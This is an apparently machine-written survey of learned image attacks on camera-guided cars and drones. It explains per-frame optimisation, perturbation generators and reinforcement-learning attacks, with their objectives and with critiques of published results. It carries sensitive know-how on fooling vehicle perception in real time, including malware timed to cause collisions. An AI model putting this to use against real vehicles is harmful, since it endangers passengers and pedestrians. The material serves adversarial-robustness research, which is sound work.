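# Learned image attacks against vision-guided autonomous vehicles

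## Vision-guided vehicles and the ways their images can be altered

A vision-guided vehicle is a car or drone whose steering or speed depends on what a neural network computes from camera images. Examples include drones that follow a walking person and cars with camera-based lane centring. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image can make such a network produce a badly wrong output. A learned image attack finds those changes by training. An optimisation procedure adjusts the pixels, or a second network that produces them, until the vehicle's network, called the victim model, makes the kind of error the attacker wants.

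Research on learned image attacks against vehicles is a branch of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Much of the early work in that field concerned still photographs, where the attack ends once the network mislabels a picture. But a vehicle moves in response to the network's output, and the movement changes the next picture. This feedback causes much of the difficulty in attacking vehicles and much of the doubt about how dangerous the published attacks are.

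### One frame through the loop

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes about the simplest version of a vision-guided vehicle. NVIDIA's network, DAVE-2, takes the image from one front-facing camera and outputs a single number, $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres. The number is zero for driving straight, negative for a left turn and positive for a right turn. The team collected about 72 hours of human driving and trained the network to minimise the squared difference between its output and the human driver's $1/r$. The network has no explicit lane-detection component.

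Their simulator passes the first frame of a recorded drive to the network, which returns a steering command. A model of the car's dynamics turns that command into a new position and heading. The simulator then warps the next recorded frame to show the view from the new position and passes it to the network, and the cycle repeats. If the virtual car strays more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts one intervention and puts the car back.

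Bojarski and colleagues also found that they could not train the network on good driving alone, because the car would slowly drift off the road. They added shifted and rotated images, with steering labels that would bring the car back to its proper place in two seconds. If one wrong steering command moves the car slightly off centre, the next image shows the shift, and a network trained this way steers back. An attack that spoils a single frame may therefore achieve very little.

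*Learning Image Attacks toward Vision Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris, 2021) simulates a drone that uses an object detector, YOLO, to put a bounding box around each car in the frame and give it a confidence score. When there are several cars, the guidance system targets the box with the highest confidence. It measures the distance in pixels between the centre of that box and the centre of the image, and uses the box's area to estimate how far away the car is, since a nearer car fills more of the frame. A controller converts these measurements into velocity commands that re-centre the box and keep its area within a set range. The cycle repeats with a new frame ten times a second.

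Errors in the box thus become errors in motion. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, worked out how large they can get for a drone that follows a person. Under a pinhole camera model, an object of size $s$ at distance $d$ spans $p = fs/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length. Suppose the drone tries to hold the box at the size it had at the starting distance $d_0$, and an attack shrinks the reported box to a fraction $k$ of its true width. The drone then advances until

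$$k\,\frac{fs}{d} = \frac{fs}{d_0}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = k\,d_0 .$$

If the tracker consistently reports a box at half its true width, the drone follows at half the distance. The paper's version of this relation includes an extra constant because the patterned object and the person differ in size. The derivation assumes that the error lasts until the drone has closed in, which is a much stronger requirement than an error in one frame.

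Open-loop testing runs an attack on recorded frames, while in closed-loop testing the vehicle's response determines the next frame. Xie and colleagues fault earlier attacks on trackers for ignoring that response. The loop is the same for newer driving networks that output a planned path instead of a steering angle, including those that process text alongside images. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), for instance, a generator produces a realistic image from the simulated traffic, the network under test returns a planned path, and the traffic simulator executes the path before the next image. In that paper, "adversarial" refers to the paths of surrounding cars, and the pixels are not tampered with.

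### Adversarial examples

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term adversarial example for an input that stays similar to the original, by some measure of distance, but changes the model's prediction to one of the attacker's choosing. To put that formally, let $x$ be a camera frame, $f$ the victim model, $y$ the correct output, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from $y$. A perturbation $\delta$ is an array of changes to the pixel values of $x$. The attacker looks for

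$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value and $\varepsilon$ is the size limit. An attacker who wants one particular wrong output $y'$ minimises $L(f(x+\delta),\,y')$ under the same limit. For the steering network, $L$ can be the squared error in $1/r$, and $y'$ might be a gentle left turn. A detector offers more choices. The one in Yoon and colleagues' experiments has a grid of 14 by 14 positions with five boxes at each, so 980 candidate boxes in all, and the attacker can try to raise the probability of "car" at one of them while lowering it at the rest.

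How small is small? *AD$^2$* (2026), which tests attacks on two published driving networks in the CARLA simulator, limits one of its attacks to $\varepsilon = 4$ or $8$, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. Yoon and colleagues compute the altered frame as

$$\tilde{x} = \max\big(\min(x + \alpha w,\,255),\,0\big),$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ set to 10 or 20, so no pixel value moves by more than about 4 or 8 percent of the range. (As the formula stands, the perturbation can only brighten.) They also penalise distance from the original image during training. It is not obvious why malicious software should need to keep its changes this small, since often no person looks at the frames that go into a detector. The limit seems partly an inheritance from work on photographs, though it does give different attacks a common scale and may make the alteration harder for an automatic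 check to find.

A patch is a visible pattern confined to one area of the image, but its content and contrast are unrestricted within that area. If $m$ is a mask equal to 1 inside the area and 0 elsewhere, the input $x$ becomes $(1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker optimises the pattern $p$.

Most of these searches use the gradient $\nabla_x L$, the list of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights and leaves the images alone. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. For small changes,

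$$L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big) \approx L\big(f(x),y\big) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L ,$$

and since a camera frame can have hundreds of thousands of pixel values, a shift of a few levels in each, in the direction its derivative indicates, can add up to a large change in the loss.

### What the attacker knows

Computing that gradient exactly requires access to the victim's parameters, which is the white-box setting. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines white-box more strictly, as complete knowledge of the driving system down to the sensor parameters. It surveys 53 papers on autonomous driving published up to 2021. Of the attacks in those papers, 66.7 percent were white-box by this definition, 24.1 percent were gray-box, with part of that knowledge missing, and 9.3 percent were black-box.

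Definitions of these terms vary. Shen and colleagues count an attack as gray-box if it needs the model's confidence scores, whereas NIST treats both predicted labels and confidence scores as results of "query access", which it associates with black-box evasion. In wider usage, black-box means that the attacker has access to at most the victim model's inputs and outputs.

An attacker without access to a model's gradients can estimate them by submitting slightly different versions of an image, recording how the output changes, and inferring from many such queries which direction raises the loss. Yoon and colleagues object that this still requires an iterative search for every image, which is hard to fit into the control loop of a moving vehicle.

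The alternative is a surrogate model, a network the attacker can inspect and trains against in place of the victim. If a perturbation trained on the surrogate also misleads the victim, the attack transfers. Transfer has to be tested, because the two networks may differ in ways that prevent it, and much depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, the "proxy" detector is a copy of the detector that guides the drone. An attacker can easily obtain such a copy if the vehicle runs an unmodified public detector, but in other cases their results don't show whether the attack would transfer. Xie and colleagues also design their attack with full knowledge of the tracker, arguing that an attacker could buy the same drone and reverse-engineer it. They then tested three commercial drones as black boxes, and report that the attack affected the flight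 of all three.

### Where the image changes

Malicious software can alter the frame after the camera has recorded it and before the victim model processes it. Yoon and colleagues study this setting. It gives the attacker the most exact control, because every pixel value reaches the model as computed and the perturbation can change from frame to frame as the vehicle moves. It also requires the most from the attacker, who, according to Shen and colleagues, needs internal access to the driving system, its computing platform or the environment in which engineers develop it. Yoon and colleagues assume that the malware is already in place.

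Even then, the attacker's software does not control the scene, the vehicle's physics or the readings of other sensors, which may contradict the camera. At ten frames a second, it has a tenth of a second to produce each perturbation. The malware in Yoon and colleagues' set-up also has no access to the drone's position or velocity, so it relies on a state estimate, which is a summary of past frames.

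An intruder with this much access may still alter pixels instead of overwriting the steering commands, because control over the camera feed does not necessarily bring control over the motors. That depends on how the vehicle's software separates its parts. Shen and colleagues found only six attacks (11.1 percent) that came through software of any kind, including backdoors planted during training. The figure is low partly because they excluded papers that assumed digital perturbations without justifying how an attacker could introduce them.

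An attacker can change an object in the scene without access to the vehicle, simply by putting something where the camera will record it. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments with patches on the rear of a leading vehicle, the road surface, a billboard and small flying carriers. Of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' survey, 63.0 percent altered the physical surroundings, and most of those changed the surface texture of an object.

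The attacker gives up control over how the pattern reaches the network, because distance, viewing angle, light, weather and the camera's processing all alter it. A printed pattern also cannot change as the vehicle approaches, so one design has to work across many frames. Researchers call a perturbation or patch universal if it is trained to do this. Shen and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between the changes an attacker can make in the world and the pixel changes that would mislead the network. For example, an optimiser may find a perturbation that no sticker or sign could produce.

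An attacker can also interfere with the image at the camera, between the scene and the software. They might shine a laser into the lens, use sound to disturb the camera's stabiliser, or stick a translucent film with coloured spots over the lens. Laser and sound attacks need equipment within range of the vehicle, and the laser has to reach a camera that may be moving. Applying film requires brief physical contact with the camera, and the attacker cannot adjust the film afterwards.

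The physics of the sensor determines which changes to an image are possible. In one experiment that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues summarise, a laser exploited the way many cameras record an image row by row to produce a coloured stripe across the picture, and the network misclassified the colour of a traffic light. The stripe only had to be in roughly the right place, and the same laser could not have set thousands of pixel values one by one. Sensor attacks made up 27.8 percent of Shen and colleagues' sample, a figure that also covers interference with lidar, radar and satellite positioning.

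### What "end to end" means

Papers in this field use "end to end" to describe both vehicles and how attacks learn. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define an end-to-end vehicle as one in which a single model maps sensor inputs directly to control actions. DAVE-2 fits this definition, and *AD$^2$* applies the term to the systems it attacks in much the same way. An attack's learning should be called end-to-end only if its parameters are trained on the vehicle's eventual behaviour, or on the whole chain leading to it. An attack can be trained this way even if the vehicle has a separate detector and controller, and not all attacks on end-to-end driving networks are.

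The difference shows up in the objective. Take an attack generator $G_\phi$, a network with parameters $\phi$ that produces a perturbation in one forward pass. Training it on the victim model's error alone means solving

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,L\big(f(x+G_\phi(x)),\,y'\big)\big],$$

where the frames $x$ come from a fixed collection. Training it on the vehicle's behaviour means solving

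$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big], \qquad s_{t+1} = F\big(s_t,\; C(f(x_t+G_\phi(x_t)))\big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the vehicle and its surroundings at time $t$, $x_t$ is the frame the camera records in that state, $C$ is the controller, $F$ is the physics, $R$ scores the outcome, and $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, discounts later scores. The frames depend on $\phi$ only in the second problem, where every perturbation the generator makes can move the vehicle and so change the frames that follow.

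A low value of the first objective guarantees little about the second. Shen and colleagues give the example of a detector that misses an object too far away to matter for emergency braking, and note that object tracking can compensate for a missed detection. An attack can therefore succeed at component level, on one network's output, without succeeding at system level, on the vehicle's behaviour.

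Training on behaviour needs a signal from the vehicle's motion back to $\phi$. Differentiating through the whole chain can provide this signal, but only if every link has usable derivatives. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) point out in *UNDREAM* that the driving simulations researchers use are non-differentiable. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it learns by trial and error, which only requires the simulator to run. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action, and training tries to maximise the total reward over time.

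Yoon and colleagues use both kinds of objective. Their generator learns from the detector's error, while a higher-level attack policy learns from the drone's motion. At each time step, the policy chooses where in the image the detector should detect a nonexistent car. In one scenario, the policy's reward was 0.1 for each step in which the drone moved faster than 0.1 metres per second and −0.1 for every other step, plus the drone's final distance from its starting point.

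Many papers use "end-to-end" more loosely. Phute and colleagues use the term "end-to-end adversarial attacks" for a software framework that combines photorealistic simulation with differentiable rendering, a way of generating images that also supplies derivatives. Xie and colleagues describe an "end-to-end optimization pipeline" that adjusts a pattern according to the tracker's output over a series of simulated images. In those images, the distance to the drone shrinks by a preset amount at each step, whether or not a real drone would have moved. They measured closed-loop behaviour afterwards in real flights, but the training signal came only from the networks' outputs.

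## From optimising each frame to training a perturbation generator

An attacker who trains against the victim model's output can optimise either of two things: the pixel changes for one frame, or the parameters of a network that will supply pixel changes for every frame. Write $\ell(x,w)$ for the attack loss when perturbation $w$ goes onto frame $x$, with lower values better for the attacker. Per-frame optimisation solves

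$$\min_{w}\;\ell(x_t,w)$$

and starts again when the next frame arrives. Training an attack generator $G_\phi$ means solving

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(x,G_\phi(x))\big]$$

once, over many frames, before the attack begins. (Yoon and colleagues write $\theta$ for $\phi$.) The per-frame search has an unknown for every pixel value and needs a fresh gradient from a detector at each step. A trained generator needs no gradient at all.

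The price is precision. Whatever perturbation the generator produces for a frame, a search on that frame could in principle have found it too, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\min_{w}\ell(x,w)\big]\;\le\;\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(x,G_\phi(x))\big].$$

The generator falls short of the per-frame optimum if it is too small to represent the best perturbation for each frame, or if the vehicle meets frames unlike those in training. But the inequality is guaranteed only if the per-frame search reaches the minimum, and there may not be time for that while the vehicle is moving.

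### Optimising one frame at a time

In 2019, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, attacked two networks that predict a steering angle from a single camera image. They used 33,608 images from a public competition run by the online school Udacity. One network followed the design of NVIDIA's DAVE-2, and the other, called Epoch, was much smaller. For their first attack they reduced the output to left, straight or right, and for each image solved

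$$\min_{w}\;\|w\|_2 + c\,\Big[\max_{j\neq t} Z_j(x+w) - Z_t(x+w)\Big]^{+},$$

where $Z_j$ is the network's raw score for direction $j$, $t$ is the direction the attacker wants, and $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative values with zero. Once $t$ has the highest score, the bracket is zero and only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce. The weight $c$ sets the balance between the two, and the team found it by binary search.

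They tried to push 300 images towards both wrong directions. Every attempt against Epoch succeeded, with an $L_2$ norm (the square root of the summed squared changes) of 0.82, or roughly one brightness level in 255 for a typical pixel value. For the NVIDIA-style network they report a norm of 121.01, which is hard to believe as it stands. The images had 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, with values scaled from 0 to 1, so the largest possible norm is $\sqrt{128\cdot128\cdot3}\approx 222$, and 121 would mean changing a typical value by more than half its range. Yet they describe the altered images as very similar to the originals, only darker. Perhaps the two figures are on different scales.

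Their second attack treated the steering angle as a number again and maximised its squared error. Across 100 images, the squared error rose by a median factor of 2.43 and a maximum factor of 69. A factor of 69 in squared error is a factor of about 8 in the error itself, and it is easier to reach when the original error is close to zero. In their printed example, the predicted angle moved from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. All of these tests used recorded images. The direction attack took about 5 seconds per image against Epoch and 25 against the larger network. In that time, a vehicle processing ten frames a second would have processed another 50 and 250 frames respectively.

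Many perception systems also pass their detections to a tracker, which makes a brief attack harder. The tracker estimates each object's position and velocity, usually with a Kalman filter, which combines the object's predicted motion with each new measurement. At 30 frames a second, one recommended setting drops an object only after 60 frames without a matching detection, and accepts a new object only after it has been detected in six frames. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that an attack that only erases an object's box would therefore have to succeed on about 60 frames in a row.

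One attack on object tracking shifts the detected bounding box. It first computes the largest shift at which the tracker will still match the box to the same object. It then optimises the pixels inside a patch until the detector stops reporting the true box and reports the shifted one. The tracker infers a sideways velocity that the object doesn't have. When the detector reports the true box again, it may be too far from the predicted position to match, so the false track can persist for up to 60 frames while the real object goes untracked for six.

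On 20 clips that the team hand-picked from 100 random ones, the attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while erasing the box succeeded at most about 25 percent of the time. An attack counted as successful if the object's box no longer matched any existing track when the attack ended. The clips were recordings, so no car braked or swerved. Needing only three frames cuts the total work, but the frames are consecutive, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each. Jia and colleagues instead let their search run until the patch met its requirements.

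*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reuses that pixel objective and adds a neural network to decide when to attack. It defines the safety margin as the distance the car can travel without a collision, minus its stopping distance. The network, which has three hidden layers, takes the current margin, the relative velocity and acceleration of the nearest object, and a number of frames $k$, and predicts the margin after $k$ frames of attack. The attack begins only if the predicted margin falls below a threshold for some $k$, and it lasts for the smallest such $k$.

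The team tested it in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which used lidar as well as cameras. Timed attacks ended in a crash in 299 of 568 runs (52.6 percent), compared with 29 of 568 (5.1 percent) when the same manipulations came at random times. This is a fair comparison and shows a large effect. Their headline claim of 33 times more emergency braking is weaker, because its baseline chose objects as well as times at random and ran in a different driving scenario. In matched scenarios, emergency braking rose less than threefold, from 27.0 to 75.2 percent of runs.

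The simulator halts when an object comes closer than four metres, so every such run counted as a "crash", though some may have been near misses. Jha and colleagues' counts give overall crash rates of 83 percent with pedestrians and 22 percent with vehicles. The 84.1 and 31.7 percent in the paper's summary are the rates for the more successful type of attack in each case. Jha and colleagues attribute the difference between pedestrians and vehicles to the lidar, which detected vehicles at distances where it missed pedestrians and so contradicted the altered camera images more often for vehicles.

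The experiment doesn't settle whether an attacker could compute the images in time. The team implemented the attack steps by fault injection, a testing method that inserts errors into running software, and left out the details of the pixel computation for lack of space. They report only 4 percent extra load on the graphics processor, which is hard to reconcile with a full search on every high-resolution frame. The crash figures are therefore good evidence about timing but weaker evidence about learned perturbations. Yoon and colleagues observe that neither Jia's team nor Jha's set out to make the search fast enough for a control loop.

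### Moving the search into training

A way round the problem already existed for still photographs. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained feed-forward networks to turn an image into an adversarial example in a single pass. A year later Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator $G$ with the objective

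$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell_f\big(x+G(x),t\big) + \beta_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}_x\max\big(0,\|G(x)\|_2-c\big).$$

The first term is the victim model's loss for the attacker's chosen class $t$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ comes from a discriminator, a second network trained to tell altered images from originals while the generator is trained to fool it. The last term is zero until the perturbation's norm exceeds $c$.

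The trained generator produced 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds, while iterative optimisation took more than three hours. But the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step per image, needed only 0.06 seconds, so a large part of the time saved comes from not iterating. None of these times includes training the generator. Xiao and colleagues call their setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the victim model's gradients only while training the generator.

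In one test, the generator seems to have been more precise than per-frame optimisation. In a public challenge to attack a hardened network that reads handwritten digits, the generator cut the network's accuracy to 88.93 percent, while the optimisation-based attack cut it only to 91.69 percent. A perfect search for the same objective would have done at least as well as the generator, so the optimiser must have stopped short of the minimum or used a slightly different objective. Per-frame optimisation's theoretical advantage therefore helps only an attacker who can run it to convergence.

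### A loss with four terms

Yoon and colleagues adapted the generator to a vehicle's object detector. They use the word anchor for each of the detector's 980 candidate boxes. Their generator receives a compressed version of the frame together with a target anchor, which a separate attack policy chooses at each time step. Let $p_n$ be the probability of "car" that the detector assigns to anchor $n$ in the altered frame $\tilde{x}$, let $n^*$ be the target anchor, and let $N$ be the number of anchors. The generator minimises

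$$\underbrace{-\ln p_{n^*}}_{\text{target}} \;+\; \lambda_0\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}-\ln(1-p_n)}_{\text{suppression}} \;+\; \lambda_1\,\underbrace{H(x,\hat{x})}_{\text{reconstruction}} \;+\; \lambda_2\,\underbrace{d(x,\tilde{x})}_{\text{distance}},$$

where the $\lambda$s are weights. (The paper's own definition of cross-entropy lacks the minus signs, but minimising the loss makes no sense without them.)

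The target term falls as the detector becomes more confident of a car at the chosen anchor. The suppression term falls as the detector becomes less confident of a car anywhere, so that the real car's box disappears and the false one replaces it. The generator works from a compressed code of the frame, and a decoder tries to rebuild the frame from that code as $\hat{x}$. The reconstruction term penalises the difference between $\hat{x}$ and the frame, which forces the code to keep the content of the scene but does not directly help to deceive the detector. The distance term keeps the altered frame close to the original.

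Suppose the detector had three anchors, and the attacker wanted to move its detection from the first to the third:

| | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 (target) | Target term | Suppression term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| After | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The target term drops from $-\ln 0.1$ to $-\ln 0.9$, but the suppression term stays at $(2.30+0.11+0.11)/3$ even though the attack has worked perfectly. The suppression term averages over all anchors, including the target, so the false detection adds exactly as much to this term as the true one did.

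With the other anchors held fixed, the target and suppression terms together are lowest at

$$p_{n^*} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_0/N}.$$

For $\lambda_0=1$, the best value for the false detection is 0.75 with three anchors and 0.999 with 980, so the conflict nearly vanishes in the real detector. But the averaging also gives little weight to removing a genuine detection. Cutting one from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the suppression term by only $2.2/980$, or about 0.002, while creating the false detection lowers the target term by 2.2. If $\lambda_0$ were 980, to give the two equal weight, the best value for the false detection would drop to 0.5. That could still be enough, since the false box only needs a higher confidence than the real one.

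In addition to the distance term, the scale $\alpha$ limits brightening to 10 or 20 levels, and clipping reduces any result above 255 to 255, the largest value the image can store. A pixel at 250 with $\alpha=20$ and $w=0.9$ would reach 268, but clipping limits the change to 5 levels instead of 18. The attack can therefore brighten an already bright sky only slightly. Where clipping takes effect, a small change in $w$ no longer changes the image, so the gradient is zero and the generator learns nothing from that pixel.

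Yoon and colleagues train the generator on random batches of frames and target anchors from stored simulation runs. The generator's objective therefore averages over scenes recorded while this vehicle was under attack, a much narrower range than all the streets the vehicle might fly over.

### Seven milliseconds against three hundred

Yoon and colleagues compared their attack with per-frame optimisation on a desktop computer with an NVIDIA RTX 2070 graphics card. Their generator took 7.0 milliseconds per image, while ten steps of iterative optimisation took 307.5 milliseconds. The 10 Hz control loop allows only 100 milliseconds. A car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) travels about 0.1 metres while the generator runs and 4.6 metres while the optimiser runs. By the time the optimiser finishes, three newer frames have arrived and the perturbation no longer matches the camera's current view.

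The generator also reached a lower average loss than the optimiser, 17.2 against 19.5, but the two overlap a good deal, with standard deviations of 4.5 and 7.2. The optimiser was too slow to run in the loop, so the team ran the simulation with the generator, saved the images, and applied the optimiser to them afterwards. The comparison therefore covers computing time and loss, but not how the drone would have moved under the slower attack.

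As a test of speed, comparing the generator with ten optimisation steps if anything favours the optimiser, because only three steps would fit between frames. Each step takes about 31 milliseconds, since it sends the frame through the detector and the gradient all the way back. Once trained, the generator runs without the detector.

The comparison isn't a fair test of quality. If both methods minimise the same loss on the same frames, a search that runs to the minimum must average 17.2 or lower. The ten-step search averaged 19.5, so it needed more steps. This is unsurprising, since Chernikova's team needed several seconds per image. A more informative test would have included a long search, to measure how much precision the generator loses, and a three-step search that starts from the previous frame's perturbation, since frames a tenth of a second apart look much alike. On a card a little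 over three times as fast, the search would complete ten steps within the 100-millisecond deadline, though the generator would presumably speed up as well.

### A generator against drone trackers that skip layers

*When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator to attack trackers for drones with little computing power. These trackers are transformers, networks made of a stack of processing blocks. To save computation, a gate at some of the blocks computes a score from the input and skips the block if the score is too low. When an image's score is at the threshold, an arbitrarily small change to the image can switch the block on or off. The output then jumps by a fixed amount $D$ however small the input change $2\epsilon$ becomes, so the ratio $D/2\epsilon$ has no upper limit.

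Their generator learns to reverse these decisions. For gate $k$ at frame $t$, let $\eta_{t,k}$ be 1 if the gate runs its block on the clean frame and −1 if it skips it, and let $l_{t,k}$ be the gate's score on the altered frame, shifted so that the threshold is at zero. The main term of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}=\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_{t,k}\,l_{t,k},$$

which falls as each score moves towards the opposite decision. Three further terms flatten the map in which the tracker marks the target's likely position, push its internal features away from their clean values, and keep the image close to the original. A separate module concentrates the perturbation on the parts of the image that attract most attention. The last layer of the generator limits every change to 2.5 percent of the pixel range, in either direction, so this perturbation can darken as well as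 brighten. The team trained on nine-frame segments of video while the victim tracker's parameters stayed fixed.

The generator cut the AVTrack tracker's success rate (a score for how well the predicted box overlaps the true one) from 65.0 to 8.2 on the DTB70 benchmark, and to between 7.0 and 10.4 on five others. RTAA, an attack that optimises a perturbation for each frame, reduced it to 12.4 on DTB70 with a slightly larger perturbation limit. The tracker ran at 79.5 frames a second alone, 62.5 with the generator and 4.6 with RTAA, so the generator added about 3 milliseconds per frame and RTAA about 205.

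Here the generator is both stronger and faster than per-frame optimisation, but the attacks also differ in their targets, because RTAA does not target the gates. When Liang and colleagues removed the gate term from their own loss, the success rate recovered to 35.9, making their attack far weaker than RTAA. The generator's speed advantage therefore seems to come from the generator itself, but its strength seems to come from the choice of target. Some of the speeds also seem to reflect the implementation. An attack that adds one universal perturbation to every frame ran at 11.4 frames a second in their test, although adding a fixed array should take almost no time.

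The team found better evidence for the role of the gates by swapping the gate decisions between the clean and attacked runs without changing the images. Restoring the original decisions on the attacked images raised the success rate on DTB70 from 8.2 to 50.4, while imposing the attack's decisions on clean images lowered it from 65.0 to 37.0. Most of the damage thus depends on the gates, though wrong decisions alone don't reproduce all of it. Puzzlingly, the appendix reports that the tracker scored 65.6, about the same as without an attack, when the weight of the gate term was reduced to 0.1, but only 35.9 when the term was removed entirely.

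All six benchmarks use recorded video, so the attack could not change the camera's path and the results are open-loop. One error can still make the next search fail, because a tracker of this kind looks for its target in a region around the last predicted position. On DTB70, the predicted box lost half its overlap with the target after about 25 frames on average under attack, compared with 176 without it.

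The attack also depends heavily on knowing the target tracker. A generator trained against one tracker did less damage to others, which Liang and colleagues attribute to differences in how each tracker's gates divide up the possible inputs. LGTrack, which has gates in only three of its blocks, kept a success rate of 37.6 on DTB70, down from 65.1, even when the generator was trained specifically against it.

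## Learning an attack over time with reinforcement learning

An attack can apply the most damaging perturbation to every frame and still fail to mislead a vehicle. Suppose a simple tracker follows one object by moving to each newly detected box, unless the box is more than 20 pixels from the last position it accepted. If an attack puts the false box 100 pixels away in every frame, the tracker rejects it every time. If the attack instead moves the false box 15 pixels further in each frame, the tracker accepts each one and is 150 pixels off after ten frames, even though the detection error is less than 100 pixels for the first six.

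A large error can also end the attack early. Erasing the target's box may produce the highest possible loss on a frame, but a drone that hovers whenever it has no target will then stay in place. A false box with a lower loss might have made it move. The loss on one frame misses this difference because it doesn't depend on what the vehicle does next. Reinforcement learning replaces that loss with a reward for the vehicle's behaviour, summed over time.

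### Redirecting a Pong agent

*Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) used an early version of this idea to attack agents that play Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Each agent was a deep Q-network, which takes recent frames as input and estimates the total future reward after taking each available action. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate.

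The agents had learned to win, with a reward of 1 when the ball got past the opponent and −1 when it got past the agent. The attackers instead received a reward of 1 whenever the ball hit the centre fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not the opponent's paddle was there to return it.

This attack would be hard to train one frame at a time, because no frame is labeled with the wrong output the attack should cause. Where the ball lands depends on how the paddle hits it, which depends on paddle movements several frames earlier, and the reward arrives only after the ball has crossed the screen.

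Tretschk and colleagues put a perturbation network, of the kind Baluja and Fischer had proposed for photographs, in front of the victim. They then treated the two networks together as a single deep Q-network to be trained for the attacker's reward. Write $G_\phi$ for the perturbation network, $Q$ for the victim with its parameters frozen, $s$ for the recent frames, $a$ for the action, and $r^A$ for the attacker's reward. Training solves

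$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-Q(s+G_\phi(s),a)\big)^2\Big],\qquad y=r^A+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar{Q}(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next set of frames and $\bar{Q}$ is an older copy of the combined network, which the team refreshed periodically to keep training stable. The gradient passes through the victim, but only $\phi$ changes. The objective asks for more than the attack strictly needs. A perturbation would succeed if it made the right action score highest, whereas this training tries to make the victim's scores equal the attacker's expected future reward.

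A limit on the $L_2$ norm kept the perturbations small. In the main setting, the limit was 2.82 across 28,224 pixel values, or about 1.7 percent of the brightness range per value if spread evenly. Tretschk and colleagues say that perturbations of this size were visible but would not interfere with a human player.

The team attacked eight agents, three from OpenAI's public collection and five of their own. Without the attack, the agents sent the ball to the centre about 100 times in 40,000 frames, although they had not learned to do so. Under attack, they did so about as often as five new agents trained from scratch for the centre reward. The perturbations therefore redirected the agents about as well as retraining would have.

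The baseline in this experiment also planned ahead. At each time step, one of the new centre-seeking agents chose an action, and the baseline altered the image with a single gradient step to make the victim take that action. Against the team's own five agents, the baseline forced the chosen action 86 to 95 percent of the time and earned about as much reward as the trained perturbation network. It worked only 49 to 61 percent of the time against OpenAI's three agents, which had trained for longer, and earned less.

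The planner learned in a setting where every action it chose took effect, while the perturbation network learned from what the victim actually did. Tretschk and colleagues suggest that this joint training may explain the difference, though they didn't test that explanation separately. They also didn't compare either method with an attack that ignores the future, so the experiment shows that planning over time works but not how much it improves the attack.

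Training required a lot of data. The schedule for phasing out random exploratory actions alone covered 40 million frames, which would take a drone 46 days of flight to record at ten frames a second.

### The victim as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning can train an attack like this because the attacker can treat a frozen victim as part of the environment. The usual model is a Markov decision process. It has states, actions and rewards, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the attacker's action is a perturbation, the victim's reaction and the physics determine the next state.

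*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that attacking an agent's observations, actions or rewards while it runs can be treated as a Markov decision process, called a meta-MDP. It proves that standard methods can find an optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the problem. This is less helpful for attacks on a camera, because the number of possible images makes the problem enormous.

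In practice, attackers use neural networks and lose the guarantee of finding an optimum. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) puts "optimal" in quotation marks for this reason. Its adversary receives the negative of the victim's reward at every step. In the paper's illustrated examples, a strong earlier attack made a simulated agent stop moving, but the agent still earned a small positive reward, less than a tenth of the usual amount. The learned adversary made the agent move away from its goal and collect a large negative reward. These are selected examples, but they resemble the case of the hovering drone, in that an agent that has stopped may look defeated even though an attack could have made it do much worse.

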